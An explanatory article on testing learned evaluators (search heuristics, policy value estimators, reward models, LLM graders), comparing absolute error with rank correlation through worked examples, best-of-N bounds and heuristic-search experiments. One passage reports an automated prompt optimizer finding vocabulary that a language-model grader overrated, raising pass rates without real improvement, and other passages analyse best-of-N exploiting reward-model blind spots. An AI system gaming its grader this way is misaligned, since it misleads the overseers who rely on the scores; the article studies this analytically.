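# Rank Correlation and Absolute Error as Acceptance Tests for Learned Evaluators

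## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean to accept one?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that assigns a score to each of a set of candidates, such as positions in a puzzle, plans, whole decision-making rules, or answers from another model. People build evaluators because finding the true scores would mean solving the puzzle exhaustively, running a robot a thousand times, or paying an expert to read the answer. The evaluator estimates the scores with less time and money, and a program or a person then acts on the estimates.

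Before relying on the estimates, someone has to check them against true scores for at least some candidates. One way is to measure absolute error, the size of the difference between the evaluator's score and the true score. Another is to measure rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how well the evaluator's ordering of the candidates agrees with the true ordering. Perfect scores give a perfect order, but an evaluator with imperfect scores can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

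*On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) illustrates the contrast by comparing knowing the travel time to a destination with knowing only which way to turn at each junction. If a navigation app adds ten minutes to its time estimate for every route, it still picks the fastest one, but its estimates are a poor guide to when to leave for the airport.

### Four kinds of evaluator

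In search problems, the evaluator is called a heuristic. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) defines a heuristic as a function that estimates the cost-to-go, the cost of a shortest path from a given state to the nearest goal state. For a Rubik's Cube, the cost-to-go is the smallest number of turns that solves it.

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, trained a network for this job. They started from a solved cube, made up to 26 random turns, and recorded each position with the number of turns made so far. The network learns to predict that number from the position. Their solver uses these predictions as scores in a beam search. It generates all the neighbours of the positions it currently holds, scores them, keeps the W positions with the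 lowest scores, and repeats until it reaches the solved cube. With 26 separately trained networks and a W of about 17 million, it found a shortest possible solution for 98.4% of 1,000 test scrambles according to their results table, though a passage in their text gives 97.6%.

The network never learned the distance to the solved cube. It was trained on the number of random turns used to reach a position, which is a wrong measure of cost-to-go because turns can undo one another. A position reached in twenty turns may be much closer to solved. The solver still works, partly because its wide beam makes it less sensitive to errors in the scores. A single network of the same design reached 75.4% with a W of about 262,000 and 97.3% with the larger W.

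Other evaluators score a whole policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested estimators that must work out this value using only logs of another policy's behavior. Such estimators matter when trying out every candidate would be slow or dangerous, as with robots or patients. One method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a neural network on the logs to predict the reward the candidate policy would collect from each situation onward. Fu and colleagues gave the estimators between 10 and 96 policies per task and compared the estimates with values obtained by running each policy in simulation for at least 1,000 episodes.

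These estimates can mislead badly. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms and examined the value estimates from training. On simulated humanoid tasks, the estimates suggested that one algorithm, D4PG, had produced the best policy when it had actually produced the worst.

A reward model scores the outputs of a language model, usually after training on human comparisons between pairs of outputs. Its simplest use is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes an experiment in which the language model Tulu 2 13B produces several solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and a reward model picks one. The experiment measures the gain over the language model's single default answer. Developers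 also use reward models in training, where the language model learns to produce outputs that score highly.

A language-model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score or label something. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five such models mark physics work, from short exam answers to essays and plots, and compared the results with human marks. They report how close the models' marks were to the human marks separately from how well the two rankings agreed, because a grader can match the overall spread of human marks without sorting good work from bad.

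### The parts of an acceptance test

Accepting an evaluator means deciding that it may be used for a stated purpose. An acceptance test determines this using a metric, a labelled reference set and a pass mark. The reference set contains candidates with reference scores, which are treated as true for the test and come from exact computation, real trials or human labels.

The purpose of a learned evaluator has to be named before the evaluator can be accepted, because the same result can justify one use and not another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which rates reward models by the accuracy of their preferences, concludes that a good rating is a usable guide to choosing a ready-made reward model for best-of-N sampling. For training a language model with reinforcement learning, it concludes that a good rating is necessary but not sufficient, since the outcome also depends on the details of the training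 set-up.

*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) describes a check that illustrates the four parts. The purpose is to guide A\*, a search algorithm that always expands the state with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. A\* is sure to find a shortest path if the heuristic that supplies the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. A single overestimate can void this guarantee, so the metric is the largest overestimate on any state. The reference set consists of puzzles at various scramble depths, and the pass mark is zero. When a network misses the mark, Sahay subtracts its largest overestimate from every score.

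Average error would be the wrong metric here, because a heuristic can be very close to the truth on average and still be too high on half the states. Rank correlation would be no better, because the correction subtracts the same amount from each of the network's scores, which leaves their order and therefore the rank correlation unchanged.

Sahay's reference scores are a weaker part of the design because they count scrambling moves, which give only an upper limit on the true distance to the solved state. The paper describes the resulting correction as conservative, but correcting against an upper limit can leave scores too high. If a position ten moves into a scramble is actually six moves from solved, a score of nine is three too high, yet it looks one too low against the reference score of ten. A heuristic can therefore pass this check on every puzzle in the set and still overestimate.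 Sahay reports no observed overestimates after the correction, but that finding is only as reliable as the reference scores. Exact distances can be computed for at least the 2×2 Rubik's Cube, where Chervov and colleagues found shortest solutions for their test scrambles by plain breadth-first search.

A different difficulty with human labels is that people disagree. Yeadon and colleagues used the majority view of three human markers as the reference for 1,151 school and textbook physics answers. The markers all gave the same mark on 76.7% of the answers and three different marks on 2.8%. When all three marks differ, a grader that disagrees with the reference is not necessarily wrong.

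### The metrics

Suppose there are n candidates. Write yᵢ for the reference score of candidate i and sᵢ for the evaluator's score. Three metrics describe how far apart the two sets of numbers are:

- bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)
- mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|
- mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Bias averages signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and bias can be zero even when individual errors are large. MAE prevents this cancellation by averaging absolute errors. MSE squares the errors, which gives large ones extra weight. It is also a common training loss, and Chervov and colleagues used it to train their cube networks. Fu and colleagues chose absolute error for their benchmark because it is less sensitive to a few extreme estimates.

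MSE also equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the individual errors around that bias. If every candidate has the same error, the variance is zero and all the error is uniform bias, which cannot change the order of the candidates. The variance measures differential bias, error that differs from one candidate to the next, which can change the order.

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With s̄ and ȳ for the two averages,

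r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to all the evaluator's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change it. Because r depends on how linear the relationship is as well as on order, a curved relationship brings it below 1 even when the evaluator ranks every candidate correctly.

Spearman's rho removes that dependence on shape. It is Pearson's r computed on ranks: replace each score by its position in the ordering, then apply the formula above. (Fu and colleagues print the formula with the values themselves in it, though their text makes clear that they mean the ranks.) When no two candidates tie, there is a shortcut. With dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of candidate i,

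ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Kendall's tau works on pairs. Among n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number that the evaluator puts in the same order as the reference scores, and D the number that it puts in the opposite order. Then

τ = (C − D) / [ n(n − 1)/2 ]

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, or C divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, every pair counts toward either C or D, so pairwise accuracy = (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 80%. An evaluator that guesses at random averages 50%, which sounds better than the equivalent tau of zero. Both measures need to be corrected when there are ties.

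The last metric concerns the choice that someone makes with the scores. Take the k candidates that the evaluator scores highest, and suppose that a later and more careful trial finds the best of them. Regret@k is what the shortlist has cost:

regret@k = (highest yᵢ among all candidates) − (highest yᵢ among the evaluator's top k)

It is in the units of the true score, so a reader can judge whether the loss matters. Mistakes far down the list lower rho and tau but do not affect it.

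### Five plans and two evaluators

Five plans have true scores between 0.50 and 0.58. The numbers might be chances of success. Two evaluators score them as follows.

| Plan | True score | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Evaluator A scores every plan 0.30 too high. Evaluator B is never off by more than 0.06, but it ranks the plans in reverse order. B's rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/120 = −1.

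| Metric | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.30 | 0 |
| MAE | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| MSE | 0.09 | 0.0018 |
| Pearson's r | 1 | −1 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Regret@1 | 0 | 0.08 |

B is more than eight times as good as A by MAE and fifty times as good by MSE. But A is more useful to anyone who has to carry out one plan, because it ranks the best plan, plan 5, first. B ranks the worst plan, plan 1, first, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.08, the largest possible with these five plans. Even the best of B's top three plans would give a regret of 0.04.

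B's scores are close to the true scores but useless for choosing between plans, because the true scores all lie within 0.08 of each other and an average error of 0.036 is large against that range. Fu and colleagues rescale the scores for each task so that the worst policy has value 0 and the best has value 1. On that scale, B's MAE is 0.45 and A's is 3.75. An evaluator that ignored the plans and gave each of them 0.54 would have an MAE of 0.024 in the original units, which is lower than B's.

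Yeadon and colleagues give a similar example. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a marker gives the same five marks in reverse order. The mean and spread are exactly right, but rho is −1. The average error is 4.8 marks. This is larger in proportion to the range than B's, because B also squeezes its scores towards the middle, which lowers its error without correcting the order of any pair.

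The result is different if a rule admits only plans with a true score above 0.70. None of the five plans qualify, but A scores them between 0.80 and 0.88, so it wrongly admits them all despite ordering them perfectly. B's highest score is 0.56, so it correctly rejects all five. B succeeds because every plan's true score is at least 0.12 below the threshold, which is twice B's largest error. With a threshold of 0.53, it would have wrongly admitted plans 1 and 2 and wrongly rejected plans 4 and 5. At 0.70, however, B is the better evaluator, even though A correctly picks the best plan and B picks the worst.

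## When does a decision depend only on the order of the scores?

Evaluator A's scores were good enough to choose a plan but not to decide whether any plan was acceptable. One way to tell such uses apart is to ask whether the decision could change if every score changed but their order stayed the same.

A function f is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. Replacing every score s with f(s) preserves the order of the candidates, including ties, so a procedure that only compares scores with one another makes the same choice. Such procedures include taking the top candidate, taking the top k, best-of-N sampling, and the beam search that Chervov and colleagues ran on the Rubik's Cube. Doubling all their network's predictions would not change any step of that search.

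Comparing scores with a fixed threshold depends on more than their order, because a change that preserves the order can still move a score across the threshold. Adding each score to a known quantity also makes the decision depend on more than order. Suppose one half-finished route has taken 5 km with an estimated 4 km to go, and another has taken 1 km with an estimated 7 km to go. The totals are 9 km and 8 km, so the second route looks shorter. If both estimates double, the totals become 13 km and 15 km, and the first route looks shorter, although the order of the estimates is the same. A\* search ranks states by a sum of this kind.

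Changing the scores while keeping their order can also change which model has the higher average. If one model's two answers score 0.2 and 0.9 and another's both score 0.6, the second model has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. Squaring all the scores keeps their order but puts the first model ahead, 0.425 to 0.36. Estimated rates can change too. If an evaluator gives each transcript a probability of containing a mistake, the average of those probabilities estimates the share of transcripts with mistakes. Halving every probability keeps the ranking but halves the estimated share.

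| Use of the scores | Add a constant to all scores | Multiply all by a positive constant | Apply any strictly increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top candidate or the top k | Same result | Same result | Same result |
| Compare the average scores of two groups | Same result | Same result | Can change |
| Add a known cost to each score and take the lowest total | Same result | Can change | Can change |
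| Compare each score with a fixed threshold | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Report an average score or a rate | Changes | Can change | Can change |

### When two candidates trade places

Real errors rarely amount to a tidy transformation. Write each score as the true value plus an error, sᵢ = yᵢ + eᵢ, and take two candidates with yᵢ > yⱼ. Then

sᵢ − sⱼ = (yᵢ − yⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

The evaluator reverses the pair exactly when eⱼ − eᵢ is larger than the true gap yᵢ − yⱼ, so the two errors matter only through their difference.

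Evaluator A's errors are the same on every plan, so they cancel in each comparison and A never reverses a pair. Evaluator B's errors fall from +0.06 on plan 1 to −0.06 on plan 5, in steps of 0.03. Neighbouring plans are only 0.02 apart, less than the step in B's errors, so B reverses every neighbouring pair. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) applies this reasoning to best-of-N and concludes that if a reward model's scores equal the true reward plus a constant, drawing more samples cannot systematically make the chosen output worse.

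Differential bias often depends on some feature of the candidates. If a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of every long answer, it still ranks long answers correctly against each other, and short answers too. But it ranks a long answer above a short one that is better by less than 0.2. A test set containing only long answers would not reveal this error.

Wahi recalls a production system in which an automatic optimizer rewrote a prompt and a language-model grader scored the results. One rewrite used vocabulary that the grader scored highly, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The grader's error was much larger for the new version than for the old one, so comparing their scores was useless. If the grader had overrated both by the same amount, the comparison would still have been valid.

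### What a limit on the error guarantees

Suppose no error is larger than e in either direction. Two errors can then differ by at most 2e, so the evaluator correctly orders every pair whose true values are more than 2e apart. Its regret, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the one it picks, is therefore at most 2e.

- c's true value is at least its score minus e.
- c's score is at least b's score, since the evaluator picked c.
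- b's score is at least b's true value minus e.

Combining these inequalities gives y_c ≥ y_b − 2e, so regret is at most 2e. Regret can come arbitrarily close to 2e if the evaluator underrates the best candidate by e and overrates another by e.

The same factor of two appears in reinforcement learning, where the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state is called the action gap. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that score errors of a given size can change the preferred action only in states where the action gap is at most twice that size. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reported experiments in which the gap was central to the performance of policies that pick actions by approximate values, and obtained better play from a learning rule that widens the gap.

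However, an evaluator can have zero regret and errors of any size. Evaluator A's largest error is 0.30, so the 2e rule limits its regret to at most 0.60, but its actual regret is zero. A tighter version of the rule uses the range of the errors. If all errors lie between a and b, regret is at most b − a. This bound is zero for A and 0.12 for B, whose actual regret was 0.08.

The expected loss from misranking two options is greatest when the gap between their true values is moderate compared with the evaluator's noise. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the evaluator seldom misranks a pair when the gap is large compared with the noise, and that misranking a pair with a tiny gap loses almost nothing. If the difference between the evaluator's errors on the two options is normally distributed around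 zero with standard deviation σ, the expected loss from a pair with gap g is g times the probability of a reversal. This loss is 0.046σ for a gap of 0.1σ, rises to a maximum of about 0.17σ for a gap of 0.75σ, and falls to 0.004σ for a gap of 3σ.

All of this requires a limit on every error, but validation usually reports only an average, which can be small even when the error on the chosen candidate is large. Suppose 1,000 candidates have different true values between 0 and 1, and an evaluator scores 999 of them exactly but gives the worst one, whose true value is 0, a score of 1.01. The evaluator then ranks the worst candidate first, even though its mean absolute error is about 0.001 and Spearman's rho is 0.994. With n candidates, a mean absolute error of m allows a single error as large as n × m, and a root-mean-square error of m allows one as large as √n × m.

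### Splitting the squared error

Mean squared error is squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and an exact formula splits that variance into two parts. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) gives it with a proof. With σₛ and σ_y for the standard deviations of the scores and the true values, and the other symbols as in the formula for Pearson's r,

MSE = (s̄ − ȳ)² + (σₛ − σ_y)² + 2σₛσ_y(1 − r)

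The second term compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the true values. Only the third term depends on whether high scores go with high true values.

| Evaluator | Bias term | Spread term | Correlation term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (every plan 0.30 too high) | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B (reverse order, squeezed) | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |
| 0.54 for every plan | 0 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |

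All of A's error is in the term that doesn't affect the choice, while nearly all of B's is in the term that does. The evaluator that ignores the plans has less error than B because its only error comes from the lack of spread in its scores, as the third row shows.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the correlation. If the MSE is smaller than the variance of the true values, r must be at least √(1 − MSE/σ_y²), so an MSE below 19% of the variance guarantees a correlation above 0.9. B's MSE is more than twice the variance, so the bound does not apply to B. An MSE reported without the variance of the true values gives very little information about order. Even when the Pearson correlation is high, many pairs can be reversed if a few extreme candidates supply most of the variance.

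### What happens as the choice gets harder

Selection pressure is how hard someone optimizes the scores, and in best-of-N it grows with N. As it increases, the winner's score becomes a worse guide to the winner's true value, and the winner itself may become worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomized experiments, defines separate quantities for regret and for how far the selected option's estimate exceeds its true mean. Someone who chooses the best option has zero regret but can still overestimate its value.

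The overestimate arises because a candidate can score highest through luck as well as quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates its size for a system that proposes K changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. If the system measures the candidates on fresh test cases, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by (1 − h²)σκ on average. Its true gain exceeds the average candidate's by h²σκ.

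With h² = 0.5, both quantities are about 0.77σ for 10 candidates and 1.25σ for 100. Drawing more candidates therefore improves the choice but also inflates the reported gain more. The overestimate is even larger when most changes are harmful and the system accepts only those with a positive measured gain. For a change whose true effect is a loss of one unit, measured with noise of one unit, accepted measurements overstate the effect by about 1.53 units on average.

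Fresh data remove this problem only when the errors are random. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the practice of using a model's predictions to choose decisions and then using the same kind of model to estimate the gains from those decisions. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such gains, and all but two relied on predictions in this way. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with employment as the outcome, and built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

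These predictive models can be stable, well calibrated and accurate on held-out data. Bastani and colleagues show that training a second model on separate data does not help, because both models can share the same systematic error, and the optimizer steers people towards the cases where that error is favourable. The result does not prove the published gains false, and after seeing the critique, one of the teams established gains by a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

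Whether the selected answer gets worse depends on where the errors are. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 200 is worse than all the others but scores above them. Its pairwise error, the share of pairs it ranks incorrectly, is 1%. Win rate here means the probability that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the same language model.

| N | Chance that best-of-N picks from the blind spot | Win rate of the pick |
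|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |

A second reward model might have the same pairwise accuracy but get its 1% of pairs wrong by reversing the order of the worst tenth of answers. Best-of-100 would then have a win rate of 99%, because it would almost never select an answer from that tenth.

Wahi makes a related point about how far best-of-N can shift a language model's outputs. The shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), has a known limit of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and only 3.6 for N = 100. Even a small shift may favor outputs that the evaluator misjudges, while a large one can favor outputs that it scores accurately. Quality may therefore rise steadily with N, rise and then fall, or fall from the start.

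### Small pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study what can be guaranteed when only a reward model's pairwise error is known. They measure this error on pairs of answers drawn from the language model that supplies the candidates. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair that ties under one scoring but not the other counts as ½. Without ties, pairwise error is one minus pairwise accuracy.

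They prefer this to squared error for two reasons. First, multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes its squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. Second, developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward, and it is unclear whether one exists beyond the ordering.

Pairwise error and squared error do not limit each other. If the reward model's scores are the true rewards times some large constant, pairwise error is zero but squared error can be arbitrarily large. Sriraman and Block construct the opposite case, using a set of answers in which a few are very good and the rest are nearly equal. For example, suppose one answer in ten is worth 1 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 0.005. If the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random, its root-mean-square error is 0.01 and its Pearson correlation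 with the truth is above 0.99, but it still gets about one pair in five wrong. These reversals lose little reward, though, because the swapped answers differ by less than 0.005.

Their main theorem compares best-of-N with any other policy for producing answers, which they call the comparator. The comparator's win rate exceeds that of best-of-N by at most a constant times

N × ε × log(1/ε) + (a coverage term)

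where ε is the pairwise error and log is the natural logarithm. The factor N has a simple origin. Best-of-N can return a given answer at most N times as often as the language model produces it. If the reward model gets a share ε of ordinary comparisons wrong, it can therefore get at most N × ε wrong when one side of the comparison is the answer that best-of-N selected. The blind spot above is a mild instance of this amplification.

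The coverage term measures how much of the comparator's probability lies on answers that the language model produces too rarely to appear in N draws. As N grows, this term shrinks and the first term grows, so an intermediate value of N is best.

For a reward model that orders 99% of pairs correctly (a pairwise error of 0.01), this theorem gives no guarantee about best-of-100. At N = 100, the first term of the bound is 100 × 0.01 × 4.6, or 4.6, but two win rates can never differ by more than 1. The steps of the proof give a tighter bound with no hidden constant, in which the corresponding term is 1.2, still above 1. At N = 10 that term is only 0.12, but the coverage term must be added. Against a comparator that always gives one of the best 1% of answers, the coverage term is 0.98 at N = 10 and 0.78 at N = 100, so the total exceeds 1 in both cases.

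That describes what 99% accuracy can guarantee by itself. A particular reward model may do far better, as the one with its errors in the worst tenth does. Sriraman and Block also prove that every method that samples answers and consults the reward model will, in some cases, do about as badly as their limit allows. By this worst-case standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

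Best-of-N selection still deteriorates when N is too large. A proposed remedy, which also uses only the order of the scores, is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. This amplifies errors by at most a factor of M, however large N is. In the blind-spot example with M = 10, the bad answers make up 5% of the top tenth, and the win rate settles at about 90% as N grows.

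These guarantees cover win rate but not expected reward. A win counts the same however large the margin, so a reward model can lose few comparisons and still lose nearly all the value. Sriraman and Block prove that, however small the pairwise error, any method can fall short of the comparator's expected reward by any amount. Their proof makes the true rewards arbitrarily large, which might seem unfair.

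Bounded rewards allow much the same failure. Suppose 5% of answers are worth 1 and the rest have distinct values between 0 and 0.01. A reward model orders them all correctly except that it reverses the top tenth. It misorders two random answers only when both fall in the top tenth, which happens 1% of the time, so pairwise error is again 0.01. Best-of-100 then returns an answer that beats a random one about 91% of the time, but that answer is one of the valuable ones only 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer drawn at random.

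### Small squared error and expected reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had earlier judged best-of-N less favourably in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that the reward model's squared error is small on the language model's ordinary answers, that rewards lie in a known range, and that the goal is a high expected reward. Their upper bound on the shortfall of best-of-N again has two parts. One falls roughly as 1/N and reflects the chance of finding good answers. The other is √N × ε, where ε is now the reward model's root-mean-square error. This has the same form as the largest error that one of N candidates can have when the root-mean-square error across them is ε.

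The second part grows more slowly than in the theorem on win rate. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, it reaches 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000. But the two values of 0.01 measure different things, and estimating the rewards to within about 1% of their range may be much harder than ordering 99% of pairs correctly.

With the best choice of N, best-of-N has a shortfall that scales with ε to the power 2/3, and Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot do better in general. The best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, when ε = 0.01 the shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the best possible method. Best-of-N matches this when the comparator never gives an answer a probability too many times higher than the language model does. That can hold when rewards are binary, such as when answers are marked right or wrong.

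The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, discards answers that score below a cut-off and accepts the others with a probability that rises in proportion to how far they score above it. Its performance does not collapse as N grows. In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the language model alone, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the new method because the experimenters tuned its main setting but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

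| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed small | Squared error | Pairwise error |
| Goal | High expected reward | High win rate |
| Cost of a larger N | √N × root-mean-square error | N × pairwise error × a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Proposed alternative | Weights answers by how far they score above a cut-off | Picks at random from the top 1/M |

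The theorems do not contradict each other, because their assumptions and goals differ. For binary rewards, the goals are the same, and so are the conclusions about best-of-N. When rewards vary in size, the case for win rate is strongest where the only evidence of quality is people's preferences between answers. It is weak where the true value is a measurable quantity, such as money or injuries, and a few outcomes account for most of the total.

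InferenceTimePessimism also lacks the invariance of best-of-N. Its acceptance probabilities depend on the distances between scores, so a strictly increasing transformation that stretches the top of the scale changes which answers it returns. It can use information that best-of-N ignores, provided that the distances are trustworthy. Sriraman and Block show that when only the order is trustworthy, its shortfall in win rate can be any number of times larger than that of picking at random from the top 1/M.

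## What did heuristic search find about error and order?

Puzzles and route-finding problems are well suited to comparing error with order because researchers can often compute the length of the shortest path to the goal. They can also measure how much work a search does with each heuristic, usually by counting the states it expands. Expanding a state means taking it off the list of waiting states and generating its neighbours.

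Greedy best-first search and A\* both keep such a list, and differ only in which state they expand next. Greedy best-first search expands the state with the lowest h, the heuristic's estimate of the cost from that state to the goal. A\* expands the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of the route found so far from the start to that state. Each stops when the state it picks is a goal.

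### One graph, two searches

*Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives a five-state graph on which the two algorithms return different routes from the start, A, to the goal, E. The route through B costs 8 + 3 = 11, and the route through C and then D costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The heuristic is exact, so h is 3 for B, 8 for C, 4 for D and 0 for E.

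Greedy best-first search proceeds as follows:

1. It expands A, which puts B (h = 3) and C (h = 8) on the list.
2. It expands B, which adds E (h = 0).
3. It picks E and stops, with a route that costs 11.

A\* takes one step more:

1. It expands A. The total g + h is 8 + 3 = 11 for B and 2 + 8 = 10 for C.
2. It expands C, which adds D with a total of 6 + 4 = 10.
3. It expands D, which adds E with a total of 10 + 0 = 10.
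4. It picks E and stops, with a route that costs 10.

Greedy search returned the higher-cost route even though its heuristic had no error and ranked every state correctly by remaining cost. It ignored the cost of reaching B, which was 8.

Halving or doubling every h changes nothing for greedy search, which uses only the order, but it does change what A\* does.

| Heuristic | Greedy search: route cost | Greedy search: expansions | A\*: route cost | A\*: expansions |
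|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Halved | 11 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Doubled | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

With the halved heuristic, B's total is 9.5 and E's is 10, so A\* has to expand B before it can rule out a better route through it. Underestimates therefore create extra work for A\*. With the doubled heuristic, A\* misses the optimal route. Multiplying h by a weight w above 1 is common and is called weighted A\*. If the original heuristic never overestimates, the route's cost is at most w times the optimal cost, and practitioners usually accept this loss because the search tends to finish sooner.

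The standard advice for A\* is that a heuristic should be as large as possible without overestimating. *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) tested whether this advice also holds for greedy search.

### A more accurate heuristic that made the search slower

One of their tests used the Towers of Hanoi with 12 disks and four pegs. The heuristics came from pattern databases, tables of exact solution costs for a simplified puzzle. A database for the bottom eight disks gives the cost of solving the puzzle without the other four. Adding the value from a second database, for the top four disks, gives a larger estimate that still never exceeds the true cost.

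The table gives the average number of expansions over 51 random starting positions.

| Cost of moves | A\*, one database | A\*, two databases | Greedy, one database | Greedy, two databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4,618,913 | 2,153,558 | 771 | 36,023 |
| Top disks cheapest | 329,761 | 239,653 | 892 | 4,663 |
| Top disks most expensive | 9,896,145 | 3,412,080 | 730 | 559,250 |

The heuristic with two databases estimates every state in the puzzle at least as accurately as the heuristic with one, so it is at least as good by any measure of absolute error. It halves the work of A\* when all moves have equal weight, but multiplies the work of greedy search by 47.

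With one database, all 256 arrangements of the top four disks share the same h. A player can always move these small disks out of the way without disturbing the large ones, so there is a path to the goal along which h never rises. Greedy search therefore finds a lower h after at most 256 expansions. Adding the second database removes this guarantee. Wilt and Ruml compare a state that is nearly solved except for its misplaced small disks with one whose small disks are in place but whose large disks are far from solved. The bottom database alone ranks them correctly, with scores of 1 and 9. With both databases the scores are 10 and 9, so greedy search first expands the worse state and everything it can reach from there at a score of 9 or less.

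Such a trap is called a local minimum, a region of low h from which every path to the goal passes through higher h. The same effect appears in a sliding-tile puzzle with 11 tiles. A\* performs about equally well with a database that tracks the six tiles along two edges of the board (1.25 million expansions) and one that tracks six tiles in a checkerboard pattern (1.42 million). Greedy search needs 258 expansions with the first and 11,583 with the second. Once the edge tiles are in place, the rest of the puzzle can be solved without moving them. When the checkerboard tiles are in place, h is zero, but the solver usually has to move some of them again.

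Greedy search doesn't guarantee solution quality, but Wilt and Ruml (2015) report in *Building a Heuristic for Greedy Search* that on the Towers of Hanoi, the databases with the fewest expansions also led to very good solutions.

### What the order should be compared with

If error does not predict how well greedy search will do, correlation with the true cost seems the obvious replacement. Wilt and Ruml compared both measures across ten problem domains, running A\*, weighted A\* with weights from 1.1 to 20, and greedy search in each. In the table below, greedy search "works" if it was the fastest of these and "fails" if some weighted A\* was faster. In two of the failures, City Navigation 3 3 and the TopSpin puzzle with four-disk turns, even plain A\* was faster.

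| Domain | Greedy search | Average error | Tau with true cost | Tau with number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | Works | 16% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Grid paths | Works | 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pancake sorting | Works | 2% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Towers of Hanoi | Works | 29% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | Works | 33% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TopSpin, three-disk turns | Works | 26% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
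| Sliding tiles, unequal costs | Fails | 29% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TopSpin, four-disk turns | Fails | 33% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
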